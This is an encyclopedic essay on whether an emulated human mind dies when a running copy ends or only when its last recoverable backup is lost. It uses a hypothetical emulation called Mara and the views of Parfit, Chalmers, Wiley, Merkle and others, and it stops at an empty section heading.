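# What counts as death for an emulated mind: copies, backups and the fear of losing them

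## Emulated minds, copies and backups

An emulated mind, or emulation, is a mind that a computer produces by running a detailed software model of a particular person's brain. No such mind exists yet, but philosophers, economists and neuroscientists have written about the idea for decades, partly because software differs from a living brain in ways that bear on death. An operator can stop a program and restart it, copy it, or restore it from a saved record if the machine running it is destroyed. A human who dies usually loses body, experience, memories and any hope of recovery together, but an emulation can lose them separately, so it is unclear which loss counts as death. It might be the end of a single running copy, or the loss of the last record from which anyone could restart the person. Some would count the loss of whatever the person has experienced since the latest record was saved,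 or the loss of the means to keep running.

### From brain to program

The economist Robin Hanson, who later shortened "emulation" to "em", described the basic method in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). A brain consists of small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, each with a limited number of internal states and ways to affect its neighbours. If researchers had a good enough model of how each kind of unit changes, they could take a brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run all the unit models together. The whole should behave much as the original brain did, even if nobody understands how that brain thinks. Hanson compares this to porting software, where a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding how it works, as long as they understand the language it is written in.

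*Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the idea into a technical roadmap and listed backup copies among its possible benefits to individuals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain. Second, after death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its errors, to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Third, modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses and adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings. The mapping destroys the brain, so an emulation made this way starts after the biological life has ended.

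Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain, down to some chosen level of detail. They call a model that matches only the outward behaviour a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would draw on the memory itself, or say that it had no memory of the event.

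Even an emulation in this strict sense may be missing part of the person before anyone makes the first backup. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that if the mapping software misses synapses, it could erase or distort memories, and the emulation would wake with something like amnesia. More computing time would catch more of these errors, but with diminishing returns, so somebody has to decide when the copy is good enough.

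Emulating a human brain is still a long way off. The largest whole-brain connectome so far, of a male fruit fly, covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece of one mapped in comparable detail measures about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully checked neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells. They also find that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. A connectome is also not enough to run a brain, because it gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength and delay. Patrick Mineault explained this in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*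 (2026), after online demonstrations in which fly connectomes appeared to play video games, and wrote that "We have not uploaded flies". Lifelike movement is poor evidence of a faithful model. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The resulting animal was biologically meaningless, but it walked like a fly with a high degree of realism. Most work on the human brain has other aims. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), for example, is a predictive model built from non-invasive scans, which cannot resolve single neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

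### Pausing, copying and restoring

A digital computer runs a brain model in small jumps of time. As Linssen and Koene note, the state of the model is typically well defined only before and after each jump. Let S(t) stand for the complete state after jump number t, meaning every value that the model tracks, such as voltages and synaptic strengths. Let I(t) stand for whatever comes in from the senses. The program then applies a fixed rule F again and again:

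S(t+1) = F(S(t), I(t))

Nearly everything that sets an emulation apart from a living brain follows from this line. To pause the emulation, the operator stops applying the rule. S doesn't change during the pause, however long it lasts, and when the operator resumes, the next state follows from the last one as it would have without the pause. To change the emulation's speed, the operator runs more or fewer jumps per second of outside time. Because S is only a long list of numbers, the operator can also send it down a communication line to another machine, which is how Hanson expected emulations to travel.

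A backup is a stored record of S at one moment. It is not running, so it has no experiences. Restoring an emulation means loading a backup into a computer and starting to apply the rule again. The result is a running copy with its own stream of experience, whose latest memory dates from the moment of the backup. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their report, estimate that a human-scale simulation needs one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A full backup at that level of detail should be about the same size.

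No record exists of what an emulation experiences between its last backup and its destruction. This period is the backup gap, and it is best measured in experienced time, because an emulation's speed can make experienced time very different from clock time. Hanson imagines emulations that run about 260 times faster than a human brain. One of them would experience 195 days in 18 hours of clock time.

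Copying uses the same operation as restoring, except that the original keeps running. At the moment of the copy, two machines hold the same S. Their inputs then differ, if only because they use different cameras, and so do their states. This growing difference in memory and character is called divergence. If the model includes the random behaviour of real neurons, the copies will diverge even in identical surroundings. Repeated copying would give one scanned person many descendants, some running and some in storage, together called a lineage.

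Hanson thought that backups would allow "near immortality for those who could afford it". Both qualifications in that phrase turn out to matter.

### Why human death seldom forces a choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) roughly defines dying as losing one's life, and for most of history nobody needed a more exact definition. The vital organs depend on one another, so if enough of the brain fails, breathing stops and then the heart stops, and if the heart or lungs stop for long enough, the brain fails too. A doctor who found a patient unresponsive, with no breath or pulse for some minutes, could declare death without deciding which of these failures constituted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, this began to change in the 1950s, when mechanical ventilators kept the heart and lungs working in patients with brain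 injuries that would once have killed them. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death, and people have argued about how to define death ever since. Jahi McMath was declared dead twice, in 2013 under California law based on the state of her brain, and in 2018 under New Jersey law based on the state of her heart and lungs.

The medical dispute rests on a disagreement about what dies. If a human being is fundamentally an organism, a body that still functions as a whole may be alive without a mind, but if a human being is fundamentally a person, the permanent loss of the mind may be enough for death. The two views agree about most deaths, because the body fails, experience stops, and the memories decay with the only tissue that held them.

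Recovery can remain possible after the heart stops, though usually only for minutes. When a patient's family and doctors have agreed to withdraw life support and the heart stops, surgeons who will remove organs for transplant usually wait five minutes to make sure it does not restart by itself. Doctors then declare death. A machine might still restore the circulation at that point, but nobody is going to use one. Defenders of the practice say that a loss is permanent if it will not reverse by itself and nobody will reverse it, and that a permanent loss is enough for death. Critics answer that a person may still be revivable even when others have decided not to revive them. For a human body the disagreement soon stops mattering, because the tissue decays. A stored emulation does not decay in that way, so it might remain restartable for centuries without anybody restarting it.

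The nearest human parallel to a paused emulation is a living body that doctors have frozen for later revival. DeGrazia (2021), in *Notes to The Definition of Death*, thinks that someone in this suspended state "seems neither alive nor dead". The case remains a curiosity for human beings, but an emulation might enter such a state every time its operator moves it to a new machine.

### The same person, and what matters in survival

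The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that a good enough functional copy of a brain would be conscious. We assume throughout that emulations are conscious, which leaves the question of who they are.

Two things are qualitatively identical if they have exactly the same qualities, and numerically identical if they are the same thing. Chalmers illustrates the difference with a perfect twin, a duplicate of you down to the last molecule. If someone kills you and spares the twin, you are still dead, so the twin is qualitatively but not numerically identical to you.

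Copying a mind creates a logical problem for numerical identity. Chalmers imagines a machine that scans the brain of a man called Dave without harming it. Afterwards there are two conscious beings, the biological BioDave and the digital DigiDave. If Dave were numerically identical to both, BioDave and DigiDave would have to be identical to each other. But they have different thoughts, and either could outlive the other, so Dave cannot be identical to both.

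One could choose between BioDave and DigiDave. Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, which here would presumably be BioDave. An objection is that survival then depends on who else exists. If the scan had destroyed the biological brain, DigiDave would have been Dave, although nothing about DigiDave himself would be different. The choice seems even harder when both candidates are software, since neither has the original brain.

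Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what we should care about in survival is a relation between a person now and someone later, rather than numerical identity. The relation is roughly the continuation of memories, intentions and character through the right sort of causes. Unlike identity, it can hold between one person and two successors at once. It can also be stronger or weaker, while identity is ordinarily all or nothing. On Parfit's view, someone could therefore have what matters in survival even if the later person is not them.

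Philosophers are divided on cases of this kind. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds a duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that the traveller dies. Those who explain personal identity by psychology favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while those who explain it by biology favoured death by 70% to 12%. Restoring an emulation from a backup is much like teletransportation, with the added difficulty that the duplicate comes from an earlier moment and lacks the original's most recent memories.

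### The case of Mara

One case is enough to show how the rival definitions differ. Mara is an emulation who runs at ordinary human speed. Each midnight, the firm that hosts her saves her full state at two separate sites, overwriting the previous night's save. The firm has also made a copy, Mara-2, who lives separately for a year. Nobody backs up Mara-2, so that year of experience exists only in the running copy.

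Six events may follow. They are alternatives, not stages of one story.

| Event | What stops | What remains | Experience lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The firm pauses Mara for a week | Mara's experience, for a week | Her exact state and both backups | None |
| (b) An accident destroys Mara at 6 p.m. and the firm restores her from midnight | The running copy | Both backups and the restored Mara | 18 hours |
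| (c) The firm ends Mara-2 after the year, while Mara continues | Mara-2 | Mara and her backups | Mara-2's separate year |
| (d) Both backups are lost while Mara runs | Nothing | Mara, with no backup | None so far |
| (e) A disaster destroys every copy and backup, Mara-2 included | Every running copy | Nothing | All of it |
| (f) Mara's money runs out, and the firm stores her with nobody to pay for running her | Mara's experience, with no date for a restart | Her exact state | None |

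In both events (b) and (c), a running copy ends and nothing continues from its latest state, but someone with most of the same memories lives on. More is lost in (c), because Mara-2's year is nearly 500 times as long as the afternoon and morning Mara loses in (b). The restored Mara in (b) starts up only after the accident, whereas in (c) Mara has been alive all along and has had a year of her own.

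Event (d) is also odd, because Mara need not notice it. Her experience continues without a break, and if the firm can repair the two sites by midnight, she will have backups again. Until then, any accident that destroys her also destroys the only complete record of her life since Mara-2 split off.

Events (a) and (f) may be physically indistinguishable on the first day. In each case a storage device holds Mara's state, intact and ready to run, but no computer is running it. The events differ in what people outside will do the following week.

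## Death as the end of one running copy

On the one-copy view, a running copy dies when it stops and nothing continues from its latest state. If any computer later resumes the emulation from that state, the copy has continued. But if that state no longer exists anywhere, the copy has died, even if someone soon restarts the emulation from an earlier backup.

Sonya Mann defended this view on the website Exolymph in 2016, in reply to Hanson's remark that emulated soldiers with recent backups need not fear death. When such a soldier dies, she wrote, "that is still a death", because going back to a previous copy is not the same as living on. This seemed so obvious to her that she asked her readers what she was missing.

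### What has to continue

People who hold the one-copy view can agree that the latest state has to continue but disagree about whether the computer, the computing process or the stream of experience must continue with it. Three routine operations help distinguish these versions of the view. In a pause, the firm that hosts Mara stops the program but leaves it in the machine's memory. In a move, the firm copies her state to a second machine, starts it there and erases it from the first. In a restart, the firm saves her state to a disk, shuts the program down and later loads the state into a new run of the program on the same machine. Mara loses no experience in any of them, and she would have the same memories after each.

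| What must continue | Pause | Move | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: the same computer | Survives | Dies | Survives |
| Process, strictly: the same run of the program | Survives | Dies | Dies |
| Process, loosely: a chain of states, each causing the next | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Stream, strictly: experience without any gap | Dies | Dies | Dies |
| Stream, loosely: experience that resumes where it stopped | Survives | Survives | Survives |

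The hardware version closely resembles the Physical Criterion for people, which Parfit describes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On that criterion, a person continues to exist only while enough of the same brain exists and is the brain of a living person. Gaps in activity need not matter. Parfit imagines that his gold watch once spent a month in pieces on a repairer's shelf. People may disagree about whether the watch existed during that month, but he has the same watch afterwards. A paused computer stays assembled, so there is even less reason to doubt that it is the same computer when it resumes.

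A hosting firm might move Mara to another machine because of something as minor as a failing fan, and on the hardware version each move would kill her. Even if that were true, she might not care. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose view Parfit discusses, thought that a person is essentially a brain, but he imagined a community in which everyone over 30 enters a machine once a year. The machine destroys the brain and body and builds a replica that has not aged. Members think of themselves as "series-persons", each a series of brains linked by memory and character, and for them entering the machine is not death. Parfit adds a blueprint made every day in case of fatal accidents, which is very close to Mara's nightly backup. An emulation that often changed machines would have good reason to think of itself in the same way.

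The strict process version also implies, oddly, that Mara survives if her state waits in memory but dies if it waits on a disk. It is hard to see why this difference should matter to her. A defender might reply that continuity needs intermediate stages. As Chalmers notes, if workers replace a ship's planks one at a time, it is natural to call the result the same ship, whereas a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Mara might then survive a move if the firm transferred her simulated neurons in small groups, but not if it sent everything at once.

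Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, argue against distinctions of this kind. They compare replacing a brain's neurons with artificial ones slowly, replacing them all at once, and building the same artificial brain somewhere else. The finished brain is the same in each case, atom for atom, so they conclude that neither speed nor distance can determine whether the person survives. Their argument counts against the strict process version and leaves the looser one, which requires only that each state cause the next, as the more plausible choice for software. It leaves open whether the person survives all these procedures or none of them.

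On the strict stream version, any gap in experience is a death. Parfit, again following Nagel, considers "day-persons", for whom sleep is death, and thinks that the concept draws its boundaries in unimportant places. Medicine offers harder cases than sleep. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, notes that neurons stop working below about 21°C, and that doctors have revived patients whose temperature had fallen below 14°C during surgery or after near-drowning in icy water. By his account, no neuron fired for an hour in the coldest of these patients. Nobody thinks that she died and that a stranger now has her memories. This common view could be wrong, but anyone who calls a paused emulation dead has to say the same of her.

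Allowing a stream to stop and resume avoids this difficulty but raises the question of what makes the later stream the same one. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) answers that it is "mineness", the quality that makes an experience immediately recognisable as one's own. He thinks there is a definite fact about whether any future experience will be his, but that nobody knows what this fact depends on. He cannot even explain how his own self lasts from one day to the next. If he is right, no test could establish whether Mara survives a pause. Gäb still thinks that a dying person should probably upload because they have nothing to lose, but this reason doesn't apply to a healthy emulation about to change machines.

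### Two streams and two people

The main argument for the one-copy view concerns what happens after a split:

1. After a split, there are two streams of experience.
2. Neither copy has the other's experiences.
3. One person cannot be in both streams.
4. So each copy is a person.
5. When a copy ends with no successor to its latest state, that person's stream has ended for good.
6. So the ending is a death.

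If emulations are conscious, it is hard to deny that there are two streams. A pinprick to one copy changes nothing in the other.

The claim that one person cannot be in both streams needs more defence, and the usual one is that the copies have contradictory properties. If Mara is looking at the sea while Mara-2 looks at a wall, a single person would be both seeing the sea and not seeing it. Demarest (2016), in *Fission May Kill You (But Not for the Reasons You Thought)*, argues that such contradictions are neither necessary nor sufficient for there to be two people. Time travel suggests why they might not be sufficient, since a traveller who visits her younger self could be sitting and standing at once and still be one person. A defender could instead give the more practical reason that Mara has to ask Mara-2 what she is thinking, as she would have to ask anyone else.

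On the one-copy view, a split is not a death, because both copies continue from the latest state. *Replication Ethics* (2017) considers a case that may seem to show otherwise, in which a machine destroys a man and then recreates him in duplicate. He has no grounds for identifying himself with one duplicate rather than the other, and it is hard to believe that he is both. The remaining option is that he is neither, which sounds like death.

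There are also independent reasons to think splitting is harmless. In *Personal identity memory and fission*, Pruss (2015) mentions the standard argument that copying your brain's data into another brain cannot kill you if your body is left alone. He adds an everyday case for those who explain identity by memory. When you forget a dream, the dreamer and the person who wakes both have the memories of the person who went to bed, but the person who wakes doesn't remember the dream. A memory theorist must count this as a split, so if splitting killed, nobody would survive forgetting a dream.

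### The copy left behind

Chalmers compares three ways of moving a mind from a brain to a computer. His comparison helps explain why a surviving copy seems so little consolation to the one that ends. In destructive uploading, the scan destroys the brain, so no original remains to dispute who the upload says it is.

In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn how individual neurons behave and replace them one after another. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, then considers a faster version that takes a few hours while Dave stays awake. Replacing a few neurons at a time should not interrupt Dave's consciousness, so he would have a single stream of consciousness throughout. Chalmers is reasonably confident that Dave would survive this.

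Uploading Dave without destroying his brain leaves both a biological person, BioDave, and an upload, DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave, and a pessimist will add that DigiDave would not have been Dave even if the scan had destroyed the brain. Chalmers thinks that an optimist, who believes Dave would survive destructive uploading, should reply that Dave splits in the nondestructive case and survives as both. Chalmers is instinctively optimistic, though he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain.

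Suppose somebody now kills BioDave. On the natural view, Dave is dead. On the optimist's view, one of two beings with an equal claim to continue Dave is dead, and BioDave has lost everything he was going to do. DigiDave's survival may console him, as a perfect twin's would, but Chalmers thinks that having a twin survive in one's place is much worse than surviving. With emulations, the main reason for favouring one of the two also disappears, because Mara and Mara-2 both run on ordinary computers and neither has the original brain.

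Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley base a theory of identity on this symmetry. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for later revival, cites both for the belief that any branch immediately becomes a distinct person, whose ending would be a death. On Cerullo's account, consciousness continues in every successor that has at least half of the earlier mind's psychological structure. He relies partly on patients in whom surgeons have cut most of the connections between the brain's two halves. People can survive with either half alone, so he sees no good reason to deny that both halves continue the person when both work.

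In his 2014 book *A Taxonomy and Metaphysics of Mind-Uploading*, Wiley compares the splitting of a mind to the division of a cell, which leaves two cells and no original. He treats a person as a pattern that several machines can run. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in some such way. Wiley also holds that identity runs only backwards in time, so a later person can ask which earlier person she was, but it makes no sense for the earlier person to ask which of her successors she will be.

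Cerullo prefers destructive to nondestructive uploading because leaving the brain alive creates a biological branch that will still die in the ordinary way. Wiley gives similar advice to anyone who doesn't want a branch to wake up disappointed in the old body. They reason that a branch has something of its own to lose only after it separates, and that the existence of the other branch doesn't save it then.

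### Three of Mara's events

In event (a), the firm pauses Mara for a week and then resumes her exactly where she stopped. This is a death only under the strict stream version.

Event (b) is a death on every version of this view. The accident destroys Mara at 6 p.m., and the restored Mara continues from midnight. In Wiley's terms, the restored Mara can truthfully say "I was Mara at midnight", but nobody will ever truthfully say "I was Mara at 6 p.m." Hourly backups would let her successor remember more, but they would not reduce the number of deaths.

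Event (c) is also a death, because nothing continues from Mara-2's latest state. Mara's survival doesn't change this, just as one twin's survival doesn't change the fact that the other was killed. On the one-copy view, (b) and (c) therefore involve the same number of deaths, although (b) destroys 18 hours of separate experience and (c) destroys a year. Someone who holds the view can add that (c) is worse, but the definition of death gives no reason to think so.

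### Parfit on the branch line

The best-known challenge to this way of counting is a story Parfit tells about himself. He is used to travelling to Mars by teletransporter. One day he presses the button and stays where he is, because a new scanner copies travellers without destroying them. He then learns that the scanner also seems to damage their hearts, and that he should expect his own to fail within a few days. He talks over an intercom to his replica on Mars, who promises to care for his children and finish his book. Parfit calls his own few remaining days the Branch Line and his replica's next 40 years the Main Line.

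Parfit argues that his prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would think it almost as bad as ordinary death. The replica has nearly all of the psychological connections that he thinks matter in survival, whatever causes them. The case differs from simple teletransportation in only two ways, and Parfit offers an analogy for each. The replica continues Parfit as he was that morning, without his latest memories, and their two lives overlap.

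He compares the missing memories to the effect of sleeping pills he has taken. If he stayed awake for an hour after taking one, he remembered nothing of the second half hour the next morning. He was on a branch line during that half hour. If he solved a problem then, he had to write himself a letter about it, as he would to another person. He once found such a letter under his razor. He addresses the overlap by imagining that he divides his mind for ten minutes in a physics exam. In each stream, he would be unaware of his thoughts in the other and would have to pass notes from one hand to the other, yet he could still regard both streams as his own. If that is possible, Mara's need to ask Mara-2 what she is thinking doesn't prove that they are two people.

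How long the lives overlap matters to Parfit. If the replica had lived separately for 40 years, he agrees that its survival would not be nearly as good as his own. If the overlap were ten minutes or ten seconds, he thinks it would be about as good, and he compares this variant of the branch-line case to the sleeping pill. Mara's accident in (b) is more favourable still, because the firm starts her successor only after she has ended. Mara-2's year in (c) falls between ten minutes and 40 years, and Parfit gives no cut-off.

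A defender of the one-copy view can answer that both analogies end differently from the traveller's case. The man who takes the pill falls asleep, and the same brain goes on from its latest state, minus some memories. The streams in the exam last only until he reunites his mind. When the traveller's heart fails, nothing goes on from his latest state. Mann quotes a reader who makes the same point with a different story. You are in a box, and someone tells you that a copy of you is on its way home and that you must now be "disposed of". The copy is just like you, but that doesn't seem to be a reason to agree.

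Gäb accepts Parfit's claim that personal identity is not what matters. He asks instead whether any future experiences will be his. In the Branch Line case, the replica's future experiences apparently won't be the original man's, because he is not having the replica's experiences now.

Parfit would reply that there is no such extra fact. People assume that in ordinary survival they have a specially close relation to their future selves that they would not have to a replica. *A Response* (1987) argues that what we fear will be missing after death "is always missing", so ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. Parfit allows that a mild preference for keeping one's present brain could be reasonable, like wanting to keep one's own wedding ring rather than an exact duplicate. He also admits that the branch-line case is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe,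 because the dying man has to direct his concern back to before the split and then forward along somebody else's life.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the extra fact exists. Emulation makes this question unusually stark because, if two machines hold the same state, nothing in their data marks one as the real Mara. Anyone who believes in the extra fact has to look for it elsewhere, in the hardware or in experience itself. Defenders of the one-copy view can do without it if they are content to care about a particular stream for its own sake, but to answer Parfit they must then explain why that stream deserves more concern than the wedding ring.

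### One second after a split

Suppose the firm copies Mara at noon and erases the copy one second later. The argument from two streams applies however briefly the streams last, so on the one-copy view somebody has died. One of Mann's readers raised the reverse case, deleting the original one second after making a copy, and said this was equivalent to forgetting one second of memories. Mann replied that each copy has the same drive to survive, and asked why either would accept being eliminated.

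The reader's point also applies to Mara's copy, because almost nothing unique disappears. Mara has every memory the copy had, apart from the last second. But death is usually bad for people partly because it takes away their future, and a copy that would otherwise have run for 40 years loses nearly all of those years whether the firm erases it after a second or after a year. By this measure, the death after one second may be among the worst, though few people will find that easy to believe.

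It is also unclear who has died, because two descriptions fit exactly the same events in the machines. The philosopher David Lewis, whose account Parfit discussed in 1976, held that a split involves two people who shared their earlier life, like two roads that run together before they part. On this account, the firm has ended someone who had lived through everything Mara remembers. If the split instead creates a new person, the firm has ended someone one second old who only seemed to remember a long life.

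Wiley holds that copies with identical states are one person running twice, and that they become two people when their states differ. This may happen almost immediately, or much later if both are in stasis. Until then, losing one copy is not a death. Suppose the firm runs Mara on two machines in perfect step, with identical inputs, and one machine fails. Nobody has died on this account, but if one camera had already sent a single different value, there would have been two people and the same failure would have been a death.

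Gäb's work supports the opposite view. He imagines linking two brains so that one person has all of the other's thoughts and sensations, and he thinks there would still be two sets of experiences, one belonging to each person. By that reasoning, the machine's failure might have ended somebody whose thoughts had all been the same as someone else's.

Backups raise the same difficulty. If the firm saved Mara every second, she would lose at most a second of experience in an accident, but the accident would still be a death unless the latest save happened to capture her final state. Most people who believe that Mara-2 dies in event (c) will doubt that anyone dies when the firm erases a copy after one second. They have to either say when during the year Mara-2's death became possible or accept that one death can be more complete than another.

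## Death as the loss of the last recoverable copy

On the last-copy view, Mara dies only when no running copy of her remains and nobody can restart her from a backup. Ending one running copy may destroy memories and may be bad for other reasons, but it is not a death while another copy or a usable backup survives. Erasing a copy one second after a split is therefore no puzzle, because Mara survives in the other copy. The view must still explain what has to survive and why it is enough for a different copy to have it.

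### Information-theoretic death

The view comes from cryonics, the practice of freezing people after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. In 1992 the cryptographer Ralph Merkle proposed in the journal *Medical Hypotheses* that a person is dead once the brain structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that it is "no longer possible in principle to recover them". On his website, in *Information-Theoretic Death*, he gives the example of a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working, but the magnetic pattern on its disk survives, and with enough effort someone could repair the machine with its memory intact. Dissolving the computer in acid, an example from *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, leaves nothing to repair. For a human being, a heart attack corresponds to the fall and cremation to the acid.

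The words "in principle" separate Merkle's definition from the medical ones. His criterion depends only on the state of the brain and the laws of physics, while a doctor's judgement that a loss is irreversible depends partly on the equipment available. *What Is Death?*, an extract from the book *The Future Loves You*, compares the medical approach to saying that good food has already gone off because there is no refrigerator nearby. It also notes that synapses are still identifiable at least four hours after blood stops flowing, long after doctors today would have given up. Merkle accepts that a change in our understanding of physics could change the verdict, and that even cremation might be reversible if certain kinds of time travel turned out to be possible.

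Merkle was writing about people with one brain each. If the same information exists in two places, destroying one record does not destroy the information. To conclude that the person also survives, we have to assume that a person goes wherever their information goes. In *The Terminus of the Self*, More describes this informational view of identity as essentially psychological reductionism, the family of theories that includes Parfit's. The last-copy view therefore depends on a theory of identity as well as a definition of death.

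### What "recoverable" has to cover

To restart Mara from an intact disk that holds the numbers recording her state, the firm also needs the key, if it has encrypted them, and a program that can interpret and update them.

Suppose the firm encrypts Mara's only backup with a 256-bit key and then loses the key. Someone could still try each of the roughly 10^77 possible keys until one turned the file into a working brain. That is far too many for any computer to try, but the search is possible in principle, so by Merkle's definition Mara is not dead. Now suppose the key was a string of random digits as long as the backup, which the firm used once and destroyed. Trying every key would then produce every possible file of that length, including every possible brain, and nothing would show which one was Mara's. Her information is gone, even though the disk is undamaged.

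Losing the software needed to read a backup is less certain to count as death. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* compares a badly decayed brain to Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can read because too little evidence survives. A backup in a forgotten format might be equally unreadable, but a petabyte of data would provide far more evidence, and people would still know what brains are like.

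| What has happened | Recoverable in principle? | Recoverable in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| An accident has wrecked the computer but not the disk | Yes | Yes |
| A fire has destroyed the disk | No | No |
| The firm has lost an ordinary encryption key | Yes | No, unless somebody finds a shortcut |
| The firm has lost a random key as long as the data | No | No |
| No existing program can read the format | Probably | Only after somebody rebuilds the program |

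Both standards have awkward results. If recovery in principle is enough, Mara may count as not dead even though nobody will ever be able to restart her. If recovery must be possible in practice, a mathematician who found a shortcut through the cipher would change Mara from dead to not dead without touching her backup. It seems sensible to use the practical standard when deciding how many backups to keep, and the in-principle standard before pronouncing anybody dead. Whether anyone will run a working backup is a separate question.

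### One play, many copies

In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, the philosopher Mark Walker (2011) uses the distinction between types and tokens to defend the claim that a person can survive in several copies. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, those are twenty tokens of a single type, the English word "the". Walker suggests that each copy of a person is likewise a token, and that the person type is the abstract pattern the copies share.

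He uses the distinction against an argument that a person cannot branch:

1. Several replicas of a person are not numerically identical to one another.
2. Preserving a person requires preserving numerical identity.
3. So the replicas cannot all preserve the person.

Walker applies the same argument to *Hamlet*. If the argument is about tokens, the second premise is false, because Shakespeare's manuscript disappeared long ago but we still have the play. If it is about types, the first premise is false, because two people with different copies are reading the same play. He thinks the argument about persons fails in a similar way.

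The last-copy view needs the further claim that only the type matters. Walker attributes this claim to Parfit and rejects it. He thinks losing a token is a real loss, though sometimes worth accepting. He asked people to imagine that they will have a massive stroke within twelve hours, and that aliens offer to make a replica of them with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of the two survives. Most preferred the replica to survive. He also says he would be more upset to lose his undergraduate copy of *Hamlet* than one he bought yesterday. By analogy, the end of a long-running copy would matter more than the end of a new one, even if the type survived in both cases.

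The comparison with a play leaves out that a running copy of Mara, unlike a book, has something to lose, such as her plans for the evening. She is more like a performance of *Hamlet* than a printed copy. If the theatre closes during the third act, the play's survival is little comfort to that audience. Walker can agree that a token has ended, so the remaining disagreement is about whether a token of a person is a person in her own right.

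It is unclear how anything could destroy an abstract type. If every copy of *Hamlet* burned, the sequence of words would still be an abstract object. To make death possible, the last-copy view must hold that a person survives only while there is at least one token (a particular copy) or a record from which someone could make one. People use roughly this standard when they say that most of Aeschylus's plays are lost.

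### The memory self

In *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010) draws on how the brain works to argue that people fear the wrong loss. He distinguishes the "point of view" self, which is whatever someone is experiencing now, from the "memory" self, which is everything the brain has learned, including skills and ways of recognising things. Most people identify with the point-of-view self and worry that it won't survive copying.

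Hayworth thinks there is very little to lose in the point-of-view self, because his experience when happy is more like his friend John's when happy than like his own when sad. It is also a poor guide to whether anything is missing. If a stroke destroyed his ability to understand speech while he was hiking alone, he might not notice until he got home and his wife spoke to him. Clive Wearing, whose brain damage erased his memories of past events, kept writing in his notebook that he had just become conscious for the first time, but he seemed perfectly normal when he played the piano.

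Only a few of a person's memories are active at once, but the rest are within easy reach, so people feel as if their whole past were present in every moment. Hayworth compares this to the illusion of seeing a whole scene sharply. Only a small area at the centre of vision is sharp, but the brain treats the whole scene as clear because the eyes can move to any other part within about 300 milliseconds. He concludes that the memory self is what makes someone a particular person, and that a good enough copy would have all of it.

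A defender of the one-copy view can accept nearly all of this. Two people whose headaches are exactly alike still have two headaches. Hayworth shows that the content of an experience is not unique to one person, but someone who cares about a particular stream of experience cares whose it is, however ordinary its content. He concedes that science cannot decide which self to identify with, and he gives some weight to both. But he thinks anyone who chooses the point-of-view self should conclude that all people share it and that personal death is meaningless. The one-copy defender will reject this version of the choice because it again treats similar experiences as the same experience.

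### An irreplaceable loss

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion about deleting copies, but doesn't rely on a theory of personal identity. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner. He considers the destruction worse if the thing was valuable, took a long time to create or is hard to replace. He concludes from this principle that murder, hunting a species to extinction and burning the Library of Alexandria are wrong, and that deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder. If other copies exist, deleting one seems to him "at worst like property damage", because someone can restore it.

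One attraction of this argument is that nobody has to find out whether emulations are conscious. But Aaronson says deleting the last copy is wrong because it deprives the rest of society of a unique store of knowledge and experience, whereas most people would say that murder primarily wrongs the victim. On his account, it is hard to see why killing a recluse who knew nothing unusual would be as bad as killing a great scholar. His argument is also about how bad a deletion is, rather than who has died, so someone could accept it and still believe that every running copy dies when it ends.

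Counting copies is not enough to apply Aaronson's principle. If what matters is whether anyone can replace what is lost, a copy with a year of her own memories is not a spare, because the other copies don't have those memories.

### Forty years apart

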